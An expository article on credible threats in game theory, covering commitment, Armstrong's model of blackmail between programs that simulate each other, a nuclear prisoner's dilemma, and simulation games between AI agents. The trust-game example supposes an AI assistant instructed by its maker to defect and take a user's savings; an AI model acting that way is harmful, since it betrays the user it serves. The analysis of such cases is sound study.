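# Credible threats through simulation: committing to punish what a model of the opponent reveals

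## What makes a threat credible?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. One of its long-standing problems is what makes a threat credible. One player, the threatener, says it will harm another, the target, unless the target meets a demand. Carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too, and a target that knows this has reason to doubt that the threatener will do it.

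In two online posts in 2010, the researcher Stuart Armstrong described one way to overcome this doubt, which he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence. The threatener uses a model of the target to learn what the target would do, and commits in advance to a rule for responding to whatever the model shows. Armstrong's example was a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do) in which either player can also destroy both. The method is a late addition to a theory of credible threats that economists and strategists developed mostly between 1950 and 1975, and it is hard to follow without that theory.

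### Equilibrium and the empty threat

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. A strategy is a complete plan that fixes a player's action in every situation the player might face, including ones the player does not expect. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the idea to John von Neumann, who argued in 1928 that any game that unfolds over time reduces to one in which all the players choose their strategies at the same time. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against the other players' strategies.

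John Nash, then a 21-year-old doctoral student at Princeton, built his solution concept on best replies in a one-page paper of 1950. A Nash equilibrium, as Giocoli (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium*, defines it, is a collection of strategies such that no player can improve the outcome for themselves by changing only their own strategy. In symbols, the collection ŝ is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy sᵢ open to that player,

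uᵢ(ŝ) ≥ uᵢ(ŝ₁, …, ŝᵢ₋₁, sᵢ, ŝᵢ₊₁, …, ŝₙ),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. Myerson's case for the concept is that no other prediction could survive general belief. If everyone believed it, at least one player would have a reason to do something else.

One firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and a second firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each firm 1, or fight a price war, which gives each −1. The entrant's payoff comes first in each cell.

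| | Incumbent plans to share | Incumbent plans to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Entrant enters | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Two of the four combinations are Nash equilibria. In the first, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares. The entrant's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it stayed out, and the incumbent's would fall from 1 to −1 if it fought. In the second, the incumbent plans to fight if the entrant enters, so the entrant stays out. Entering would lower the entrant's payoff from 0 to −1. The incumbent can't gain by changing its plan, because it gets 2 whenever the entrant stays out.

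The incumbent's plan to fight satisfies Nash's definition because the incumbent loses nothing by it as long as the entrant stays out. If the entrant did enter, the incumbent would abandon the plan. Backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first, shows why. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets 1 from sharing and −1 from fighting, so it shares. The entrant can work this out beforehand, and it enters because it gets 1 from entering and 0 from staying out.

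Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a definition in 1965. A subgame is the rest of a game from some later point, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players' strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame. "Enter, then share" meets this condition, but "Stay out, because entry means a fight" does not, because the incumbent's best reply to entry is to share. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994), Harsanyi credits Selten with realising that a Nash equilibrium can include irrational strategies.

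A threat is credible when the target has good reason to expect that the threatener will carry it out if the target does not comply. The target need not be certain. If the entrant puts the probability of a fight at p, entering is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, which is negative once p passes one half. Greater harm deters at a lower probability, so a price war that left the entrant with −100 would deter it at any p above 1/101. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, frames the threatener's problem in much this way. The victim can comply or resist, the threatener can accept or punish, and the threatener has to make the punishment plausible enough even though inflicting it would normally be costly or irrational. A bigger punishment does not solve that problem by itself, because if the target knows the payoffs and reasons by backward induction,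 p is zero and so is the expected harm, however large the punishment.

The argument depends on the payoffs capturing everything the players care about, and sums of money may not do that for people. *Credible Threats* (2025) studies a similarly structured entry game in which the payoffs are money and the second player can get angry. If he expected the first player to stay out, her entry surprises and frustrates him, so he prefers punishing to sharing. If he expected her to enter, he shares. Announcing a threat can then make it credible. Once the second player thinks the first believes the threat, he expects her to stay out, and her entry would make him angry enough to want to punish it when he has to decide, which is the point at which the incumbent's threat failed.

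### Threats and promises

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to give benefits to one who complies. Both burden the party that makes them, a promise when it succeeds and a threat when it fails. A threat that never failed would therefore never burden the threatener, however terrible the punishment, and this is much of the attraction of threatening something ruinous.

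Yet a threat also contains a promise. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. Suppose that the incumbent in the entry game could also damage the entrant's business elsewhere, and that the entrant expected to end up with −1 whether it came in or not. It would then have no reason to stay out. A target has a reason to comply only if it expects to do better by complying than by refusing, so it has to believe both that the threatener will punish refusal and that it will hold back if the target complies. Schelling applied the point to nuclear weapons, where a country with too great a capacity for surprise attack may induce its enemy to strike first.

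The details of a threat's condition also matter. Schelling noted that a threat of all-out retaliation gives an enemy who has decided to disobey every incentive to begin with an all-out strike, because a lesser offence would bring the same response. Slantchev uses the term salami tactics for the opposite problem. If the threat covers only an invasion, the other side can send military advisers, then tank brigades to help with training, then a division to keep order, without any single step triggering the punishment. A threatener therefore has to decide in advance how to respond to each thing the target might do, including small deviations.

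### Where the compulsion comes from

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which threats can play a role, provided that something compels the threatener to carry out the threat if the target refuses. A threatener who was free to reconsider after the refusal would usually prefer not to carry it out. Harsanyi describes this compulsion as part of what Nash meant by a cooperative game, in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, while in a non-cooperative game they cannot bind themselves at all. Myerson reports that Selten, writing in 1964, credited Schelling with asking how people manage to commit themselves, a problem that Nash's cooperative approach had assumed away.

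A commitment is a choice that a player makes in advance and cannot, or will not, revise later. Schelling's central idea, which he revisited in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, was that a player may gain power over an adversary by giving up some of their own freedom. The simplest method is to remove the tempting option. If the incumbent signs a contract that makes sharing impossible, the entrant would get −1 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it stays out and the incumbent gets 2 instead of 1. Fighting is now part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium because the contract has changed the game. The scientific background to Schelling's Nobel Prize (2005) gives the classic example of a general who burns the bridges behind his troops, and a commercial one of owners who appoint a manager with limited powers to negotiate for their firm.

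Slantchev analyzes a case with higher stakes, in which two states in a crisis each decide whether to escalate. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, both get −5. The game has three equilibria, and in the one that Slantchev finds most reasonable, each state escalates with probability one fifth and has an expected payoff of −0.2. But if one state first makes it impossible for itself to back down, the other must choose between −1 and −5. It therefore backs down, and the committed state gets 1, even though a war would have hurt both equally. Slantchev uses the notes to refute the common belief that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. A threat of mutual ruin can be credible only if that belief is false.

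Such a commitment has to be irreversible, and the target has to be able to see it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which Slantchev cites, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device that any nuclear explosion on its territory will trigger, but fails to tell the Americans. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that saying one would have to fight does not make it true, and that even when it is true, others may not believe it. Automatic punishment is also risky, because a warning system sensitive enough to catch every attack will sometimes react to a stray satellite. With no human in the loop, such a false alarm causes the disaster the threat was meant to prevent.

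A milder way for a threatener to give up its freedom is to delegate the decision to someone with less reason to relent. Schelling mentions proposals to share nuclear weapons with the allies whose resolve was strongest. Slantchev gives the example of a president who tells the Soviets that a hawkish Congress would never ratify their terms. This tactic works only if the target believes that Congress can constrain a president, and Slantchev suspects that a leader used to totalitarian government might not.

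Reputation gives the threatener a reason to carry out a threat while leaving it free not to. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets. If one resists, the extortionist punishes it to keep the other nineteen in line, and may even hope that somebody will resist. In the entry game, fighting one entrant lowers the incumbent's payoff by 2, and each later entrant deterred raises it by 1 compared with sharing the market, so deterring two entrants roughly makes up for the fight. But if everybody knows which entrant will be last, backward induction removes the reason to fight. The incumbent will share with the last entrant because there is nobody left to deter. Fighting the second-to-last entrant then achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. Reputation therefore needs some uncertainty about how many targets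 are still to come or what sort of player the threatener is.

### Leaders, followers and policies

The leader is the player who commits first and visibly, and the follower is the player who then chooses a best reply. How much the leader gains depends on whether it can commit to an action, which is a single move, or to a policy, which is a rule that gives the leader's action for each thing the follower might do.

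A small change to the entry game separates the two. Suppose the incumbent can set high or low prices whether or not anyone enters. If the entrant comes in, low prices lead to the same price war as before, with a payoff of −1 for each firm, and high prices lead to a shared market. If the entrant stays out, low prices reduce the incumbent's own payoff to 0. The incumbent has four possible policies because it can respond in two ways to each of the entrant's two actions.

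| Incumbent's policy | Entrant's best reply | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| High prices whatever happens | Enter | 1 |
| Low prices whatever happens | Stay out | 0 |
| Low prices only if the entrant enters | Stay out | 2 |
| Low prices only if the entrant stays out | Enter | 1 |

The first two rows amount to committing to an action. Committing to low prices keeps the entrant out, but the incumbent still pays for the price war and ends up worse off than if it had shared the market. Only the third row reaches 2. There the incumbent threatens to punish entry and implicitly promises not to punish staying out, which no single action can express.

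The incumbent can follow that policy because it sees the entry before it sets its prices. In games where both players act at the same moment, or out of each other's sight, the threatener has no observed action to respond to. A model of the target can replace the missing observation, which lets the threatener respond to what the target would do before the target has acted. In Armstrong's example, simulation means running or reasoning through such a model to learn what the target would do, given that the target knows the threatener's policy. Simulation does not bind the threatener, who still needs a reason to stick to the policy when the model predicts defiance. Whether a rational player could have such a reason when the punishment destroys both sides is disputed.

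## How does modelling the target make the threat work?

Armstrong argued that a threatener who can model the target should choose among policies by how the target would respond to each. A threat that works is then worth whatever the target gives up, and what the threatener would lose by carrying it out doesn't count. He set this out in two 2010 posts on LessWrong, an online forum. *The Blackmail Equation* describes a game of blackmail between two lovers, and *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the same two characters a prisoner's dilemma and then a pair of bombs. Yudkowsky had presented the model at a workshop of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Armstrong warned that his account was "filtered through my own understanding" and that any errors were his.

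### The baron and the countess

The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity, and the baron threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. If she pays, 10 units move from her to him. If he reveals the affair, the scandal would lower each of their payoffs by 100. The baron's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
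| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

If the countess decides first and the baron sees her choice, he does better by staying silent whether she has paid (10 against −90) or not (0 against −100). She can foresee this by backward induction, so she keeps her money, and his threat is as empty as the incumbent's threat of a price war.

Armstrong has the baron choose one of four policies, which Armstrong calls tactics, instead of an action. The incumbent in the entry game also has four policies.

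| Baron's policy | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Stay silent | Do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Do not pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Stay silent | Stay silent | Do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Stay silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |

The countess finds each best reply by comparing her payoffs from paying and refusing. She does better by refusing against anti-blackmail (0 rather than −110), blabbermouth (−100 rather than −110) and not-a-word (0 rather than −10). She does better by paying only against blackmail, where she gets −10 rather than −100. The baron then compares his payoffs in the last column and adopts blackmail because it gives him the most.

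The two ways of reasoning reach different answers because they treat the countess's decision differently. In backward induction, the baron takes her decision as settled and chooses the action that is best for him afterwards. When he compares policies, he treats her decision as depending on his policy and chooses the policy that leads to the decision he likes best. Revealing the affair after a refusal would leave him 100 worse off, but the countess never refuses his blackmail when she replies as well as she can.

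Armstrong took the example to an absurd extreme, in which the baron threatens to reveal the affair and then sell his children into slavery, burn down his palace and boil himself in tar. The baron would still get 10, because the countess would still pay. Armstrong's one condition was that the added horrors must not affect the baron's ability to commit himself. For a human blackmailer they very likely would, since worse consequences for him would give him stronger reasons to back out.

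### Two programs that model each other

To predict the countess, the baron has to model how she decides. She decides by predicting him, so his model of her has to contain her model of him, which has to contain his model of her, and so on. Armstrong's baron avoids this infinite regress by assuming her prediction instead of working it out. When he considers blackmail, he assumes she already believes he is a blackmailer and asks what she would do. He does the same for each of the other policies.

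Armstrong later added a formal version in which each player is a program that has the other's source code. The payoffs reduce to two short formulas. If x is 1 when the countess pays and 0 when she doesn't, and y is 1 when the baron reveals and 0 when he stays silent, the baron gets 10x − 100y and the countess gets −10x − 100y. The two programs work roughly like this:

```
Baron(countess's code):
    check that she would treat his policy as a fixed fact
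    for each of the four policies t:
        reply = Countess(t, baron's code)
        score t by the baron's payoff from t and reply
    return the policy with the highest score

Countess(X, baron's code):
    if X reveals the baron's policy:
        t = that policy
    otherwise:
        t = Baron(countess's code)
    return the better of "pay" and "do not pay" against t
```

The countess's program takes an input X, which stands for a fact she knows about the world. At the start of the game X does not reveal the baron's policy, so she runs his program to learn it. His program runs hers four times, each time with a different policy as X. In those runs she already knows his policy, so she compares her two payoffs and answers without running his program again. She answers "do not pay" three times and "pay" once. The baron's scores are 0, −100, 0 and 10, and his program returns blackmail. The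 countess then stops running it, compares her payoffs of −10 and −100, and pays.

The nesting therefore stops at a countess who models a baron who models a countess. If the baron's program ran hers without supplying a policy, she would have to run his program to find one, which would run hers again, and neither program would ever finish. In the comments, Armstrong noted that both players end up with correct models of each other. The countess gets her model by running the baron's program. After deciding, the baron can check his model by running her program, which he knows will finish because she stops as soon as she has found his policy.

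The baron's program returns a policy, which he still has to turn into an action. In the original story, he waits to see whether the countess pays. He can't wait when the two programs choose at the same moment, but one of his four simulations has already shown that she pays when he adopts blackmail. He looks up his policy's response to payment, which is to stay silent, and he knows in advance that he won't have to punish her.

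These programs compute each other's decisions correctly in this one game, but Armstrong called them incomplete because they would do badly against players in general and might fall into infinite loops. For example, the baron must first establish from the countess's source code that she would treat his policy as fixed, but Armstrong didn't say how to check this or what to do if the check fails.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a bomb

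In the second post, the baron and the countess play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Standard game theory predicts that both defect. Armstrong again lets the countess choose only an action, while the baron chooses a policy. Payoff pairs still list the baron's payoff first.

| Baron's policy | If she cooperates | If she defects | Her best reply | Payoffs |
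|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting soul | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 |
| Bastard | Defect | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| Contrarian | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 |
| Copycat | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 3, 3 |

The baron does best by copying the countess's move. She then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates, and both end up better off than two standard players would.

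The baron needs to commit only to the part of a policy that he would later prefer to drop. In the blackmail game, that part is the threat, because revealing the affair after a refusal would leave him 100 worse off. He would stay silent after a payment anyway. With copycat, it is the promise to cooperate if the countess does, because he would get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If she defects, he would choose to defect anyway, since that gets him 1 instead of 0.

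None of the four policies can get the baron the 5 he wants. He gets 5 only if he defects while the countess cooperates, which leaves her with 0. She would accept 0 only if defecting gave her less, and the worst he can do to a defector is defect too, which gives her 1. Game theorists call this her minimax payoff, the lowest payoff that the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible. No threat can push her below it, because she can always secure it by defecting.

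Armstrong then gave each player a nuclear bomb. If either player uses theirs, both are destroyed. The payoffs of this nuclear prisoner's dilemma, with −100 for destruction, are as follows:

| | Countess cooperates | Countess defects | Countess nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −100, −100 |
| Baron defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| Baron nukes | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

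The countess's minimax payoff is now −100, because the baron can nuke whatever she does. He adopts the policy Armstrong named nuclear blackmail, which is to defect if she cooperates and nuke if she does anything else. She gets 0 if she cooperates and −100 if she defects or nukes, so she cooperates even though she knows he will defect. The baron gets 5, and her 0 is 1 less than she would get if they both defected.

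A policy for the baron in this game maps each of the countess's three actions to one of his three, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. Armstrong counted nine such mappings, an easy slip because the earlier games had four policies and four cells in the payoff table. However, only nine policies differ in their effects, because if the countess nukes, both players get −100 whatever the baron does. The table below gives the result of each of the nine when she makes her best reply.

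| Baron's response if she cooperates | Cooperate if she defects | Defect if she defects | Nuke if she defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Defect | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Nuke | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |

The miscount does not affect Armstrong's conclusion. No cell of the payoff table gives the baron more than the 5 he gets from nuclear blackmail, so no policy could beat it, however many there were. The top row shows that the baron can also use the bomb to enforce cooperation, by threatening defectors while rewarding cooperators, but this brings him only 3, so he would not choose it if he cared only about his own payoff. If he responded to cooperation with the bomb, he would get at most 1, since the countess would have no reason to cooperate.

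Both players have a bomb, but only the baron gains from having one. The countess can set hers off, which gives her −100. In this model, she can't make its use conditional on the baron's policy, so it doesn't work as a threat.

Armstrong gave destruction a payoff of minus infinity. The figure of −100 comes from a later version by Yudkowsky, which *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes. Yudkowsky's players are programs that can read each other's source code, or politicians with a record of doing what they say. He agreed that the threat to nuke would work against a naive opponent, but argued that a rational player would refuse to respond to it and would rather behave like a rock, which threats can't influence.

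As long as the countess is certain of the baron's policy, the two figures give the same result, and so would any other payoff that leaves her below 0. Even a bomb that left each of them at −1 would be enough. The figures give different results once either player is uncertain. Suppose the countess thinks the baron would nuke a defector with probability p and otherwise defect. With −100 in the table, she gives in only if p is greater than 1/101, the same threshold as for an entrant facing a price war that would cost it 100. With minus infinity, she would give in at any probability above zero, even one in a trillion. Likewise, if the baron saw any chance that she might refuse, the threat would have an expected payoff of minus infinity for him and he would never make it. Small and large risks of refusal would give him the same expected payoff, whereas a finite figure would let him weigh them.

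### What gives the baron his advantage

Armstrong listed four things that the baron needs if the blackmail is to work:

- He decides after the countess, so that she can't react to what he does.
- He decides after the countess, so that he can react to what she does.
- He can commit in advance to a particular policy.
- She finds his commitment plausible.

The first two are consistent with the baron being the leader. He acts last, but he chooses his policy first, and the countess knows it before she decides.

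For two AI programs with no fixed order of moves, *The Blackmail Equation* replaces this list with six conditions:

- The players exchange source code.
- Both are rational.
- The countess can only pay or not pay.
- The baron's policies can depend on her decision.
- He models her as seeing his decision as a fixed fact that she can't influence.
- She does in fact see it that way.

A player who meets these conditions has what Yudkowsky called a superior epistemic vantage. That player picks a policy, and the other player treats it as a fact about the world.

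The result depends crucially on the sixth condition. The baron must be able to respond to what the countess does, since she would never pay a baron who could only reveal or stay silent unconditionally. But any player who moves second has that ability, and backward induction still leaves the baron with 0. He uses his belief about the countess to choose a policy, but that belief doesn't make her pay. If he had picked blackmail on a whim and she had found out, she would still have paid.

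The scheme fails without the sixth condition. Suppose a countess never pays, whatever the baron's policy. She then refuses in all four of his simulations, so anti-blackmail and not-a-word score 0, while blabbermouth and blackmail score −100. The baron therefore leaves her alone, using the same calculation that led him to threaten the other countess. His method finds a profitable threat only when the target's decision depends on his policy in the right way, which the sixth condition ensures.

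Each player needs to know how the other would respond, and reading the other's source code is one way to find out. A commenter on the post observed that in a suitable game, being told that the other player is rational and has certain payoffs may be as useful as having a full copy of its program, because those facts determine what it will do. The code may even be less useful, since the player reading it still has to work out what it does.

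The threat also works only if the baron cannot reconsider, a requirement the programs meet implicitly. Once his program returns a policy, he follows it, even if the countess refuses. She never refuses in the two games, so he never has to punish her, but she pays only because she expects him to carry out the threat. Another commenter complained that by assuming this commitment, Armstrong had avoided most of the difficulty.

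Armstrong found the same vantage in Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory that involves no threat. A predictor called Omega offers a player two boxes, one of which always contains a modest sum. Omega puts a million pounds in the other if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and nothing if it predicts that the player will take both. Omega's policy depends on the player's choice, but the player has no policy that depends on Omega's and so, like the countess, has to accept Omega's policy as a fact and choose between two actions. Omega uses its position to reward one of those actions, whereas the baron uses his to punish.

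### Corrections and a disagreement

After readers objected to the first post, Armstrong revised his argument that two players cannot each have a superior epistemic vantage over the other. He had argued that the attempt would send both into an infinite loop, but later accepted that this followed only for certain naive programs. He now argues that the two positions contradict each other, because each player would have to be right that the other takes its decision as fixed, while both were choosing policies that varied with the other's policy. A third party can still hold the vantage over the baron, as the countess's brother does in Armstrong's example when he threatens to shoot a blackmailer.

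In a footnote, Armstrong called even the new argument "a lie", because the accurate version would be tedious to spell out. In that version, the countess can imagine the baron choosing differently, if both know that this will never influence her decision. She can also have a dozen other options, if both know that she can't use them. These qualifications make the model less artificial than it looks, because the countess can think about alternatives as long as her thoughts don't affect whether she pays.

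Another revision removed a faulty inference. Armstrong had first presented one of his conditions, that the countess takes the baron's decision as fixed, as a consequence of the others. He reasoned that if a rational baron who knew both programs believed this, it had to be true. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and related results show that a reasoner cannot in general conclude that a statement is true because it would prove it. A commenter had also pointed out that Armstrong's wording could suggest that the baron made his model of the countess correct by believing it, which is wrong because his beliefs do not change how her program works. Armstrong now lists the countess's attitude to the baron's policy as a separate requirement.

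The third revision of the post added the two programs. A workshop participant had commented that Yudkowsky's talk on the subject left them confused, and Armstrong replied that they might be wiser than he was. He said he understood some formal models resembling the blackmail problem but had only a sloppy grasp of when they applied, and he promised to add one of the models to the post.

The most serious objection seems to have come from Yudkowsky himself. The commenter who made it wrote as someone who had presented the model at the workshop, and another participant in the discussion attributed it to Yudkowsky by name. The commenter told Armstrong that he had probably misunderstood the model, which showed only that "a Countess designed a particular way" can be blackmailed, not that every countess can be. Armstrong had written that the countess could not plausibly gain a vantage over the baron.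 The commenter replied that the workshop had reached no such conclusion, and that she could simply decide not to pay, whatever the baron did. If that left the baron's program stuck in a loop, the commenter considered it the baron's problem. He thought the most likely resolution was for rational players to respond to offers and not to threats.

Armstrong admitted that he had oversimplified but denied that he had misunderstood. He agreed that he had described conditions under which a countess can be blackmailed. But he maintained that a countess who already met them could not escape, because anyone able to stop treating the baron's policy as fixed had never really treated it as fixed. This is true by definition, but it gives no reason to expect a rational countess to meet the conditions, so the comment attributed to Yudkowsky is more convincing on this point. The two posts prove that a best-replying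 target loses to a threatener who can commit to a policy, but they leave open whether a rational target would best-reply.

Another commenter thought that such a countess had a defective decision procedure, and that "epistemic" was the wrong word for the baron's advantage. Armstrong answered that nobody yet knew how to build a procedure that reliably responded to offers and not to threats, so every procedure that people could then design would count as defective. That is a fair reply about the state of the field in 2010, but it doesn't show that the baron's advantage is epistemic. Each player has the other's source code and predicts the other correctly. The countess even does more modelling than the baron. He runs her program four times to reach his decision, while she runs his whole program, including those four simulations of herself, and then works out her own reply. She loses 10 because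 her program finds the baron's policy and then looks for the best reply to it, with no step at which she could choose a policy of her own.

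## Does simulating the opponent help or hurt the simulator?

The players in Armstrong's blackmail game simulate each other, but only the baron gains from it, because the countess makes her best reply to his policy. A player who always makes best replies can do worse with perfect predictions than with none, provided the other player knows about the predictions.

### Paying to look

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, worked out when this happens. They had AI agents in mind, because anyone with an agent's source code may be able to run it and see what it will do, but their definitions apply to any two players.

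They start with an ordinary game in which both players choose at the same time, and give one of them, the simulator, an extra action S. By choosing S, the simulator pays a cost c, learns which action the other player has chosen, and makes a best reply to it. If the simulated player has chosen b, the simulator gets

u₁(S, b) = maxₐ u₁(a, b) − c,

where a ranges over the simulator's ordinary actions. The simulated player gets whatever that best reply leaves them. The simulation is always right, and the simulated player either can't tell that it has happened or can't react to it. It even reveals how a coin toss came out if the simulated player used one to decide, an assumption that a follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), drops.

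If the cost of simulation is negative, so that the simulator is paid to simulate, then simulating is better than any other action. It earns the highest payoff available against whatever the simulated player does, plus the subsidy. The simulated player can therefore count on a best reply to any action, and chooses the one whose best reply suits them most. This makes them the leader and the simulator the follower. When simulation is free, the same outcome is still possible, but there may also be equilibria in which the simulator doesn't always simulate. When simulation costs too much ever to be worthwhile, the players are back in the original game.

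In Armstrong's posts, the baron both simulates and leads. Kovařík and colleagues get different results because they assume that the simulator never carries out an empty threat. Their simulator can punish only when punishing is also its best reply, which rules out nuclear blackmail. They acknowledge that this assumption limits their results and suggest dropping it in future work.

### A simulator who loses

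Their commitment game shows what the simulator can lose. The simulator chooses the row, and his payoff comes first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses L, which gives her more than R in either row. The row player's best reply is D, and he gets 2, his highest payoff in the table.

Now suppose that he always simulates. If she chooses L, he replies with D and she gets 1. If she chooses R, he replies with U, because 1 is better than 0, and she gets 2. So she chooses R, and his payoff falls from 2 to 1. The game resembles the entry game, with R as entry, U as sharing the market and D as the price war. A row player who simulates is like an incumbent who sees the entrant arrive and shares the market because a price war would leave him worse off.

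He can't credibly decline to look if looking is subsidized, because looking then gives him a higher payoff whatever she has chosen. If looking is free, the old equilibrium survives, but any small chance that she chooses R by mistake makes looking better than playing D without looking. The problem remains if looking has a small positive cost c. The game then has an equilibrium in which he looks half the time and otherwise plays U, while she plays L with probability c/2 and R the rest of the time. He gets 1 − c/2 on average, less than if looking were free.

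He can get his payoff of 2 back by committing to play D even when the simulation shows R. She then gets 1 from L and 0 from R, so she chooses L. Carrying out this threat would give him 0 instead of the 1 he could get from U, so a simulator who always makes best replies can't make such a threat.

### A simulator who gains

In the same paper's trust game, simulation helps both players. Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage them. If Bobble has instructed the AI to cooperate, the arrangement earns $50,000, which they split equally. If it has instructed the AI to defect, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

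| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice does better by trusting Bobble only if the chance that it defects is below one in five. But Bobble would certainly defect if she were going to trust it. So in every equilibrium she walks out, and both get nothing.

Bobble then shares some of its source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the AI will do. In the equilibrium where this helps, she pays for the check with probability 5/6 and trusts Bobble blindly with probability 1/6, while Bobble defects with probability 7/100. Bobble expects $25,000 from cooperating and $150,000 × 1/6 = $25,000 from defecting, so it has no reason to change. Alice expects $25,000 × 0.93 − $7,000 = $16,250 if she checks and $25,000 × 0.93 − $100,000 × 0.07 = $16,250 if she trusts blindly. These are their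 average gains compared with walking out.

Bobble must still defect sometimes, since Alice wouldn't pay for the check if Bobble always cooperated. At any cost c between 0 and 20, Alice checks with probability 5/6, because that keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble defects with probability c/100. Lowering the cost therefore makes Bobble defect less often but, surprisingly, doesn't make Alice check more often. The equilibrium in which she walks out also exists throughout this range, so the option to simulate makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

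Simulation makes Bobble the leader here too, but Bobble's best choice as leader is to cooperate, which is also what Alice wants. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which both players would do better with the simulated player as leader than in any equilibrium of the original game. Except in some games with tied payoffs, simulation then creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any original one, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. Alice also doesn't need a commitment, because walking away from a defector gives her 0 instead of −100, so her threat to do so is already credible.

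Simulation can also hurt both sides. In another of the paper's examples, two people could earn 100 each from a joint business, where one of them protects the money with a four-letter password. If the other guesses it correctly, he gets 200, but a wrong guess leads to prison and a payoff of −999, so without simulation he doesn't guess. If he can simulate the choice of password, he will steal the money, so his partner, expecting this, refuses to go into business. If the simulator could credibly promise to leave the account alone whatever he learned, both would earn their 100 again. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation never hurts the simulator, but threats of mutual harm are impossible in such games.

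### The paradox of omniscience

In *Superior Beings*, first published in 1983, the political scientist Steven Brams (2007) used game theory to ask how a being with supernatural powers would fare against an ordinary person. He found that omniscience can be a handicap. His main example was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The payoffs below rank each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the omniscient player's payoff listed first.

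| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient player swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Omniscient player drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The omniscient player foresees the opponent's move and makes the best reply. If she is going to swerve, he drives on, and she gets 2. If she is going to drive on, he swerves, because that gives him 2 instead of 1, and she gets 4. An opponent who knows this drives on, so he gets 2, which he could have guaranteed without foresight by swerving.

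Without prediction, Chicken has three equilibria: he drives on and she swerves, she drives on and he swerves, or both randomise. If the ranks are treated as ordinary payoffs, these give him 4, 2 and 2.5 respectively. None gives him less than the 2 he can guarantee, so apart from the subsidy itself, simulation can't improve on any of them. Kovařík and colleagues are therefore too hopeful about Chicken when they suggest that, in games of this kind, subsidised simulation can hurt the simulator, make no difference or even help, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached.

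Brams (1982), in *Belief in God*, had already observed that making one player omniscient, when the other knows it, is equivalent to letting the other move first. The simulation games of 2023 rest on the same equivalence. In the article's example, God chooses whether to reveal Himself and a person chooses whether to believe. Brams assumes that God would rather stay hidden whatever the person does, so God gains nothing by foreseeing the person's choice. But if the person could foresee God's choice, and God knew it, God would do better to reveal Himself, and both would be better off than without the person's foresight.

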